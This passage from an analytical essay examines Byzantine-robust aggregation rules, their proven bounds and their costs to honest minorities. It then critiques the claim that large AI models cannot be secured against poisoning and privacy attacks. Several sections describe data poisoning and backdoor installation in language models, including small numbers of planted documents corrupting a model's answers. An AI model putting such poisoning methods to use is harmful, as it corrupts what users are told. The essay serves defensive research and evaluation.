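| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median of each parameter | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing gave the highest worst-case accuracy with every rule, but the best of these accuracies is 19 points below the 98.0% that plain averaging reached without attackers. Mixing also did not help against every attack, and under one it lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0% to 81.3%. All the figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so they may overstate how well every method performs.

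### How strong the guarantees are

Krum scores each vector by its average squared distance to its n − f nearest vectors and selects the vector with the lowest score. MultiKrum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, but nobody had proved it robust until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) bounded its robustness coefficient. The paper also tightened the bounds for Krum.

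The table applies the proven bounds to 100 contributors. A coefficient of 1 means that the squared error can be as large as the honest spread.

| Rule | Bound on κ, one Byzantine | Bound on κ, ten Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| MultiKrum, averaging n − f vectors | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Mixing, then Krum | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| Lowest value possible for any rule | 0.01 | 0.13 |

MultiKrum's upper bound is lower than Krum's in both columns, but it stays above 1 however rare attackers become. Bareilles and colleagues also prove that MultiKrum's coefficient is at least four times the lowest possible value when fewer than a third of contributors are Byzantine. With one attacker among 100, the coefficient is therefore between 0.04 and 1.3. These bounds don't establish whether MultiKrum improves as attackers become rarer, as mixing does.

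Allouah and colleagues call mixing optimal because its error matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, but that factor is large. With one attacker among 100, mixing followed by Krum guarantees a squared gradient of at most about 2.2G² after long training, nearly 900 times the lower bound of about 0.0026G². The experiments suggest that the upper bound is too pessimistic, since mixing helped greatly with four attackers among 17, where the proven reduction factor is above 1 and so guarantees no reduction.

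### Faster training when the server has a similar loss

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, show that a robust rule can be analysed simply as a source of slightly wrong gradients. If the true honest gradient is g, the squared error of the combined gradient is at most κG² + κB²‖g‖². Standard results on inexact gradients then show that gradient descent brings the honest loss to within

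$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{\mu(1-\kappa B^2)}$$

of its minimum, provided that κB² is below 1. Here μ is a lower limit on the loss's curvature. For rules whose κ is close to the lowest possible value, this matches the lower bound up to a constant factor as long as the share of attackers is far enough below the breakdown point.

Their analysis also leads to faster algorithms. One algorithm assumes that the server has a substitute loss whose curvature differs from that of the honest loss by at most Δ. The server might compute this loss from its own sample. The number of communication rounds then grows with Δ/μ instead of L/μ. If L is 1,000 times μ and Δ is ten times μ, training takes about a hundredth as many rounds, ignoring constants, but the server has to solve a harder problem in each round.

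The substitute loss has to match the curvature of the honest loss, but not its minimum. In linear regression, curvature depends only on the inputs, so a server with typical inputs but unreliable labels could still use this method. Matching the curvature only makes training faster, and does not reduce the error caused by attackers and by disagreement among honest participants.

Acceleration, a more conventional way to speed up training, reduces the share of attackers the guarantee covers. In the worst case, ordinary gradient descent tolerates a Byzantine share of order μ/L, while Gaucher and colleagues' accelerated method tolerates one of order (μ/L)^1.5. If L is 100 times μ, these shares are 1% and 0.1%, again ignoring constants.

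### When several contributors hold every fact

When honest contributors differ, bounding their disagreement still leaves some error, but redundancy can remove it completely. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) describes Gupta and Vaidya's 2f-redundancy condition, which requires every group of at least n − 2f honest contributors to have the same best model as all the honest contributors together. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) explains that an algorithm can recover that model exactly if and only if this condition holds.

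Suppose two of ten contributors are Byzantine. Any six honest contributors must then lead to the same model as all eight honest ones. The server can examine each group of eight contributors and accept one whose subgroups of six all lead to the same model. At least six members of any group of eight are honest, so the accepted group's model must be the right one. The eight honest contributors pass this test, so the server can always find a group to accept. If some six honest contributors led to a different model from all eight, the model would depend on the other two, and the server could not tell whether those two were attackers.

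Trying every group is impractical with many contributors, so usable algorithms need further assumptions. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) proves exact recovery without a central server under such assumptions, and notes that 2f-redundancy is also necessary in that setting.

The redundancy condition fails if only one honest contributor holds a fact. If only one has the page on Marander, for example, leaving that contributor out changes the best model. For the best model to stay the same when any f honest contributors are left out, at least f + 1 honest contributors must hold each fact. This is also the number of true reports needed to outnumber f false ones. Exact recovery is therefore possible only when the data contain none of the singletons that, in Feldman's theory, an accurate learner must memorise.

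*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) describes the condition as trivially true when all contributors draw from the same distribution. That is correct for their expected losses, but with finite samples, random variation usually gives different groups slightly different best models. This is why *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* describes exact redundancy as hard to achieve in noisy systems. The survey also describes a weaker version, which lets the best models differ by a limited amount and is necessary and sufficient for a deterministic algorithm to come correspondingly close to the right model.

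A developer who owns the data can create redundancy by copying it. If two machines may fail, giving each example to five machines ensures that at least three working ones hold it, though this takes five times as much computation. Copying protects against faulty machines but not against poisoned data, because every copy of the Linz page contains the same false information.

### Trusted examples and short lists of answers

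Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, assume that only a fraction α of the examples come from the distribution the developer wants to learn about. Attackers may choose the rest freely, even if it is most of the data. If α is a half or less, they can invent a second dataset that looks as plausible as the real one, so no learner can reliably give a single accurate answer. But a learner can still give a short list that contains at least one accurate answer.

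If 20% of the data are real, the dataset can hold at most five separate groups of that size, so attackers can create only about four convincing alternatives. False data that resemble the real data cannot move the estimate far, and false data that differ greatly form separate groups. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues prove that some answer on the list has an error of order σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors, where α is the fraction of the data that are real and σ limits their standard deviation in every direction. When α is 20%, σ/√α is about 2.2σ.

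The developer can then use a few verified examples to choose an answer from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect about log m examples to be enough for a list of m answers. On their own, ten verified examples in 10,000 dimensions give an average that may be wrong by about 32σ. Combining them with untrusted data could reduce the error to a few σ, even if four-fifths of the untrusted data are false.

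An error of a few σ may still be too large. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods could produce only low-accuracy lists, so a learner that used trusted data to pick an estimate from such a list also had a large error.

Trusted data also have to cover the disputed question. Suppose a list contains two models that differ only in whether they answer "Graz" or "Linz", and one question in 10,000 concerns Marander. A developer who verified examples at random would need about 23,000 for a 90% chance of including that question. Finding where the models differ and checking that one fact in an archive would take much less work. A list can therefore help even when it does not settle the answer, as long as someone can check the disputed fact.

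People produce too much text for anyone to check all of it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that English Wikipedia contains about 4 billion words, while a billion people who each write a page a day produce about 10¹⁵ words in a decade. The choice of trusted examples also determines whose data the learner treats as genuine. If they all come from the majority, the learner may choose the majority's answer and treat an honest minority's answer as one of the false alternatives.

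### Separate models for separate groups

Contributors who disagree can be given separate models. Charikar and colleagues apply their method to data from several groups by treating each group in turn as the real data and the rest as potentially false. They can separate the groups accurately, even with false data present, if the groups' averages are at least about σ/√α apart, where α is now the smallest group's share. The required distance grows as the smallest group's share shrinks, from about 10σ when it supplies 1% of the data to about 100σ when it supplies 0.01%.

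Separate models remove disagreement between groups but leave each model with fewer honest contributors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 honest contributors speak a rare dialect. If they get their own model and agree with one another, an attacker needs 100 fake accounts to match them. A shared model also reaches its breakdown point at 100 fake accounts if only these 100 people have data that affect some parameter. In that case, separation makes the dialect no harder to attack, although it may protect everyone else from an attack aimed at the dialect.

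Personalised models take separation further by giving each contributor their own model. In the framework that Farhadkhani and colleagues studied, contributors with enough honest data get roughly the model they want, whatever others send, but they learn less from other people. Suppose each of 100 honest contributors has 100 examples and wants to estimate 100 numbers, and each example measures every number with a variance of 1. Working alone, a contributor has an expected total squared error of 1. A shared average reduces this to 0.01 plus the squared distance between that contributor's true values and the group's average. Sharing therefore helps only those contributors for whom this squared distance is less than 0.99.

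Personalisation can preserve a fact that only one contributor knows, but only in that person's model. Other people's models can answer a question about Marander only if information passes between models, and an attacker can poison them in the same way.

### One account per person and a cap on influence

To make a cap on the number of attackers credible, a developer might check identities and also limit how much each person can change the model. Centred clipping, one of the rules that Karimireddy and colleagues tested, sets such a limit. The server starts with a guess v and computes

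$$v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\Big)$$

No contributor can move the result by more than τ/n, where n is the number of contributors. If ten of 1,000 verified contributors are attackers, together they can move the result by at most 0.01τ. Without identity checks, an attacker could add 1,000 fake accounts and move it by about 0.5τ.

The same limit applies to honest contributors. Suppose the guess matches the majority's view, and 5% of contributors hold data 10τ away from it. An ordinary average would move 0.5τ towards them, but the clipped result moves only 0.05τ. A larger τ would give both this minority and attackers more influence.

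The right value of τ depends on how much honest contributors differ, which the server does not know. Karimireddy and colleagues left open how to choose τ automatically, though simple settings worked well in their experiments. Gaucher and colleagues proposed a related rule that nearly matches the lower bound on κ.

Identity checks do not stop a real person from publishing the Linz page. They may also exclude honest people who cannot prove who they are or need to remain anonymous. In that case, a platform could become safer from fake accounts but lose some of its rare knowledge.

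### What robust rules cost honest minorities

A rule with a finite κ must sometimes ignore an honest minority, for the same reason as an algorithm with a finite constant C. If n − f contributors send exactly the same vector, they might be the only honest ones, so the rule has to return that vector even when the other f contributors are honest too.

The server's choice of f therefore determines how large a minority the rule can ignore. A server that prepares for ten attackers among 100 contributors must ignore ten honest dialect speakers whenever the other 90 contributors agree exactly. If it prepares for 30 attackers to be safe, it must ignore 30 honest dialect speakers whenever the other 70 agree exactly.

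In practice the other contributors rarely agree exactly, and preprocessing can preserve some of the minority's influence. In the earlier example, where 11 contributors send −1 and ten send 1, the median is −1. If the server first averages random pairs, each average is −1, 0 or 1, and the −1s and 1s are usually about equal in number. The median of the averages is therefore usually 0, which is close to the true average.

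Karimireddy and colleagues repeated their test on unbalanced MNIST data, divided by digit and with no attackers, using buckets of two contributors.

| How the server combines updates | Accuracy without bucketing | Accuracy with bucketing |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Median of each parameter | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

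Bucketing let the models learn rare digits that the rules had ignored. Most of the harm to contributors with those digits therefore came from the choice of rule, not from robustness itself. Under the copying attack on divided data, bucketing also raised the geometric median's accuracy from 78.9% to 91.2%. Krum with bucketing reached only 53.2% in the same test.

These results do not extend to a fact that only one contributor holds. If one of 20 contributors sends 1 and the others send 0, bucketing in pairs produces one average of 0.5 and nine of 0, so the median is still 0. Mixing does not help either, because the 19 who agree are one another's nearest neighbours. The MNIST experiments report overall accuracy, which would barely change if a model failed only on questions that a single contributor could answer.

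### Can a server check that honest contributors agree?

Many robust rules can be used without knowing G, because they require only an upper limit on the number of attackers. But a developer who wants to know how large the error might be needs a bound on G, and cannot reliably get one from data that may be corrupted. In the earlier example of eight contributors who send 1 and two who send 9, the honest spread is 0 if the 9s are false, but 12 if the 9s are honest and two of the 1s are false.

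The server can sometimes show that a proposed bound is too low. If at most two of ten contributors are attackers, at least eight are honest. So if even the most similar eight vectors are far apart, the honest contributors must disagree at least that much. To confirm that the honest contributors nearly agree, the server would need every group of eight to be close together, and a single attacker can prevent this by sending an outlier. The bound also has to hold for every setting of the parameters, but the server receives gradients only for the settings reached during training.

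We can therefore trust the bound only if we know how contributors got their data. A company that distributes its own examples at random among its machines has good reason to expect a small G. A public platform does not control who holds which data, and the people with the rarest knowledge may make G large.

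## Does the theory show that large AI models cannot be secured?

The theory does not show that every large model is insecure. It shows that no training method can guarantee a small error on every problem in which honest users differ, and the step from there to language models has gaps. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* makes the case for taking that step. El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not set their argument out in numbered form, but it amounts to this:

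1. An accurate large model has to memorise a great deal of data, which takes a very large number of parameters.
2. Most of the data come from users, some of whom are fake or malicious.
3. Honest users differ greatly from one another.
4. Training such a model securely is at least as hard as estimating an average securely.
5. When honest users differ greatly in many dimensions, every secure estimate of their average has a large error.

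They conclude that a large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure, meaning both private and resistant to poisoning. They accept that training can withstand poisoning when most users are honest and each has plenty of data from the same source. Their conclusion therefore depends on how well its premises describe real models.

### How much a model must hold

El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their argument that models need to memorise partly on Feldman's long-tail theory and partly on an estimate borrowed from Turing. The human brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses. If only 1% of them are essential for conversation, a model needs about 10¹³ parameters to converse as well as a person. People also expect models to know more than any one person, including everything in Wikipedia, so the number may be higher.

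The long-tail theory supports the need to memorise rare facts, but it does not imply any particular number of parameters. The estimate from synapses is much weaker, because the 1% is a guess, a synapse need not correspond to a parameter, and the paper calls the calculation an oversimplification. A developer could also keep rare facts in an archive that the model can search. The model would then need to store less in its parameters, but the developer would have to secure the archive.

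### Who writes the training data

The main argument for relying on users is that they write so much. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that all the world's books contain about 10¹³ words, a hundredth of what a billion internet users write in a decade. They also point out that books are not always reliable either, since the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual once listed homosexuality as a mental illness. Half of the training data for PaLM, a language model that Google described in 2022, came from social media conversations and another 27% from web pages. Books supplied 13% and Wikipedia 4%.

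These proportions describe one model from 2022, and a developer can choose a different mixture. Licensed text comes from publishers the developer can identify. Text generated by another model involves no fake users directly, but it may repeat falsehoods that the other model learned from them. Filtering also helps, at least against crude attacks. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates a 0.13% chance that a planted comment survives into the final training data. Facebook removed billions of fake accounts in 2019, which shows that such accounts are cheap to create but doesn't show how much training text they supply.

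Still, the premise holds if even a small amount of malicious text gets into the training data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 malicious documents were enough to install a simple backdoor, so a developer would have reason to worry even if only a few percent of the data came from open websites.

### Can one model fit everyone?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that honest users differ, since a reader can often tell who wrote a message from its style alone. People also complete phrases such as "my name is" or "vaccines are" differently, and would still do so however much text each supplied.

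This premise is in tension with the claim about memorisation. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that large models perform best when they fit all their training data. If one model can fit every honest user's data, the lower bound based on disagreement between users does not apply. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the shared optimum despite attackers if B², which measures how much honest users' gradients differ along the way, is small enough. With one attacker in 1,000 users and the constant in their condition set to 1, the limit on B² is about 17.

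Whether a model can fit everyone depends on how much the context reveals. If one user's earlier messages praise Roger Federer and another's praise Serena Williams, a large model can learn to complete "the greatest of all time tennis player is" differently for each of them. Without that context, no model can fit both users perfectly. (Using the context also has a privacy cost, because the model learns who tends to write what.)

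B² also exceeds the limit when knowledge is rare. If only one honest user in 1,000 has data that affect a parameter, and the losses are quadratic, B² is 999. So Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem weakens the argument when many users write about a subject, but helps little with a page like the one on Marander.

### From averages to language

*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) proves that secure training is at least as hard as secure averaging. The proof takes any learner that works for all sufficiently smooth losses and gives it an artificial problem. Each honest participant j holds a vector x_j and has a loss equal to the squared distance from the parameters θ to x_j. The average loss is lowest when θ equals the average of these vectors, x̄.

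The learner's guarantee is that the average honest gradient is no longer than C times the largest difference between two honest gradients. In this problem, the average gradient is 2(θ − x̄), and the gradients of participants j and k differ by twice the difference between their vectors. The guarantee therefore becomes

$$2\,\|\theta-\bar x\|\;\le\;C\cdot 2\max_{j,k}\|x_j-x_k\|$$

The 2s cancel, so the learner's estimate of the average is within C times the largest distance between two honest vectors. (The full proof includes an extra factor that can be made arbitrarily close to 1.) If no algorithm can estimate averages that accurately, no learner can satisfy this guarantee for every loss.

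But a language model's developer only needs a method that works for language, not for every loss function. Finding the shortest route through a set of towns is hard in general but easy if all the towns lie along one road. To prove that language modelling is also hard, someone would have to encode arbitrary vectors as text and show that a securely trained language model would reveal their average.

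El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that training depends on averaging because gradient descent averages users' gradients at every step. Developers normally train models this way, but a step along a quite inaccurate gradient can still reduce the loss. Some secure methods do not average gradients across the whole dataset. Deep Partition Aggregation, for example, trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

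A limited version of the premise does hold for language. The probability that a model should give to "Federer" is an average, the share of honest users who would complete the sentence that way. Suppose a million users complete it and 1,000 of them are malicious. By the same argument as for contributors who send numbers, no method can guarantee an error below about 0.05 percentage points, which hardly matters. But if only three users ever complete some rarer sentence and one of them is malicious, no method can guarantee an error below 25 points. The smallest error that can be guaranteed depends on the share of attackers among people who write about the question, and an attacker can choose a question that few people write about.

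### One malicious user in a thousand

El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider a model with 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in 1,000. They calculate that no method can guarantee a squared distance below about 10⁶ between the estimated average and the true average of the honest users' vectors.

A squared error of a million has to be compared with the size of the vectors. The bound on the squared error is (f/(N − f))² times Δ², where f of the N users are malicious and Δ is the maximum length of a vector. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that Δ grows as the square root of the number of parameters, so Δ² is 10¹². The squared error is therefore a millionth of the maximum squared length, and the error itself is a thousandth of the maximum length. The table repeats the calculation for smaller models.

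| Parameters | Squared length of a vector | Smallest guaranteed squared error | Error per parameter, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 1 | 0.001 |
| 10¹² | 10¹² | 10⁶ | 0.001 |

The relative error is the same in every row, so this bound gives no reason to think that a model with a trillion parameters is harder to secure than a model with one parameter. If the developer scaled every vector down to length 1, the bound on the squared error would be one millionth for all three models.

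The bound also describes a worst case in which all the honest users' differences lie along a single line. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) surveys what is possible when the differences are spread more evenly. Suppose honest vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. With 10¹² parameters, a typical vector lies about 10⁶ from the average, which matches the length that El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume. The table ignores constants and assumes unlimited data.

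| Honest vectors | Method | Squared error, 0.1% false |
|---|---|---|
| Differences along one line | Any | At least 10⁶ |
| Bell-shaped | Median of each parameter, or geometric median, under the worst attack | 10⁶ |
| Variance of at most 1 in every direction | Best possible | 10⁻³ |
| Bell-shaped | Best possible | 10⁻⁶ |

The two medians do badly because false vectors can look ordinary when examined one at a time. If an attacker's vectors all lie 10⁶ from the true average in the same direction, each is about as far from it as an honest vector is, but together they can move the estimate by about 1,000. They also raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about a billion, so a method that looks for directions with unusual variance can find them. Diakonikolas and Kane credit two research groups with the first such methods that run in a reasonable time.

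These better methods need a great deal of data, which gives some support to El-Mhamdi and colleagues' argument. Reaching the smallest error in the table requires on the order of d/ε² honest vectors, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the false share. Here that is 10¹⁸ vectors, about a hundred million for every person alive. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) points out that with less data, even the average of the honest vectors alone misses the target by more than this error.

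The shortage of data is a separate problem from poisoning, though. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) gives the best achievable error for bell-shaped data as being of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}+\varepsilon$$

with n vectors. For a billion users and 10¹² parameters, the first term is about 32 and the second is 0.001. Nearly all the error comes from having too few users, and it would remain if every one of them were honest.

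Real gradients may resemble neither case. If the lengths of language gradients follow a power law, their variance may be far above 1, which would make the calculation that assumes a bell-shaped distribution too optimistic. Even then, the opposite extreme would not necessarily be realistic.

### Distance is not damage

A bound on how far the parameters are from the optimum does not determine how much worse the model performs. If the loss has curvature c in some direction, moving the parameters a distance r from the optimum in that direction raises the loss by cr²/2. When r² is 10⁶, the increase is 0.0005 if c is a billionth and 500 if c is 0.001. Large networks have many directions in which the loss is almost flat, so even a large error in the parameters may do little harm. But a small change to the parameters might install a backdoor or change the model's answer for Marander's birthplace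 to Linz while leaving the average loss almost unchanged.

Hoang, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper, later made a related criticism of the theory in *The poison of dimensionality*. He writes that the case against large models had mostly relied on proofs that attackers can keep the gradient at the end of training above the order of √D, where D is the number of parameters, and that it was unclear whether a model attacked in this way would be worse than one trained with fewer parameters. His theorem on linear models answers part of this question by showing that an attacker can make any chosen model a point where training stops. But he calls his results "far from conclusive" and says that neural networks remain to be analysed.

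### The privacy half of the argument

The number of parameters matters more for privacy than for poisoning. With N users and d parameters, and vectors of squared length d, the squared error of a differentially private average is at least of order d²/N², up to logarithms. El-Mhamdi and colleagues infer that accuracy requires far more users than parameters, but this again ignores the length of the vectors. Divided by the squared length, the bound is d/N². This ratio grows with the model, unlike the bound for poisoning, but it is only about a millionth for 10¹² parameters and a billion users. The bound would rule out any useful private estimate in the worst case only if N were at most of order √d, or about a million users for a model of that size.

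El-Mhamdi and colleagues reject several apparent counterexamples. Some developers of large models apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which leaves the earlier training data unprotected. Others protect each record rather than each user. With an ε of 3 per record, a secret that someone repeats in five emails has a combined ε of 15, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of more than three million. Apple's iOS 10 used an ε of 14. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also observe that differential privacy protects a person only from the effects of that person's own data, so it does not protect a child whose parents discuss the child's illness in their messages.

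These are good reasons to distrust loose claims of privacy. However, the lower bound concerns averages of arbitrary vectors, so it does not directly cover language modelling. It also applies only to methods that satisfy differential privacy for whole users, and a model may fail that standard without revealing any particular secret.

### Honest users, fake majorities and later fixes

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the usual assumptions are, if anything, too favourable to developers. They would not be satisfied with even a perfect estimate of what honest users write, because real people also write hate speech and spread propaganda they believe. They also worry about "mute news", their term for important subjects that receive too little attention. In one of their examples, the sugar industry supported research on the dangers of fat to distract people from those of sugar. A model that accurately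 reflects what its users write would neglect the same subjects.

This is a serious objection to imitating users, but it would apply equally without attackers. It concerns what developers should want a model to learn, and lower bounds on robust averages are irrelevant to that.

Their second worry is that generative models make fake accounts so cheap to create that malicious users may soon no longer be a minority. Robust rules would then lose their guarantees. The danger is real for an open platform that weights all accounts equally, but smaller for a developer who selects sources. However, selection may exclude people with rare knowledge but no recognised publisher.

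They also expect later fixes to fail. Fine-tuning on reliable data can reduce harmful outputs but does not guarantee safe responses to unexpected prompts, and testing can cover only a fraction of the prompts people will use. Google reported in 2017 that 15% of each day's searches were new. In a 2019 study of YouTube, searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while searches for "climate modification" returned mostly unscientific ones. Fixes may not carry over to new cases. In 2018, after criticism, Google changed how it translated gender-neutral pronouns from Turkish, but the same problem appeared with Hungarian in 2021.

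These examples show that patching known failures is unreliable. Most of them come from search, recommendation and translation, and none measures how often a fine-tuned language model fails. More importantly, the lack of a guarantee does not prove that one is impossible. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a little training against a known backdoor nearly removed it, but a developer has to suspect the behaviour first.

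### From impossibility to a moratorium

El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that regulators should presume that large models break the law, including Europe's data-protection rules, until developers prove otherwise to an independent agency. They compare this with the certification of aircraft and medicines. They also call for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment and commercialisation of large models, and of any high-dimensional model trained mostly on varied data from users. The moratorium would cover recommendation systems as well as chatbots.

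The presumption does not need an impossibility theorem, because developers have not shown their models to be secure and are better placed than the public to produce the evidence. If no large model could ever be secure, the proposal would be undermined, since requiring proof of security would amount to a permanent ban. A regulator could avoid this by certifying a narrower claim, for instance that a model's advice on drug doses would not be corrupted by 1,000 false documents in its training data.

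They also want developers to train models without a central server, because whoever controls the server could plant an undetectable backdoor. But when El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues tested two decentralised methods on image classifiers with up to 23 million parameters, both slowed training. The faster method slowed it by a factor of up to 1.7 when participants had similar data, and by almost three times as much when they did not. The other was more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

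The case for a moratorium also depends on the judgement that deploying these models does more harm than good. The 2022 paper offers scenarios and rough figures as evidence. For example, if only 1% of YouTube's billions of daily recommendations concern vaccination, climate change or mental health, tens of millions of recommendations a day could endanger lives. This is a reason to care about the security of such systems, but it does not measure how many of those recommendations an attacker could change, or how many would be worse without the model.
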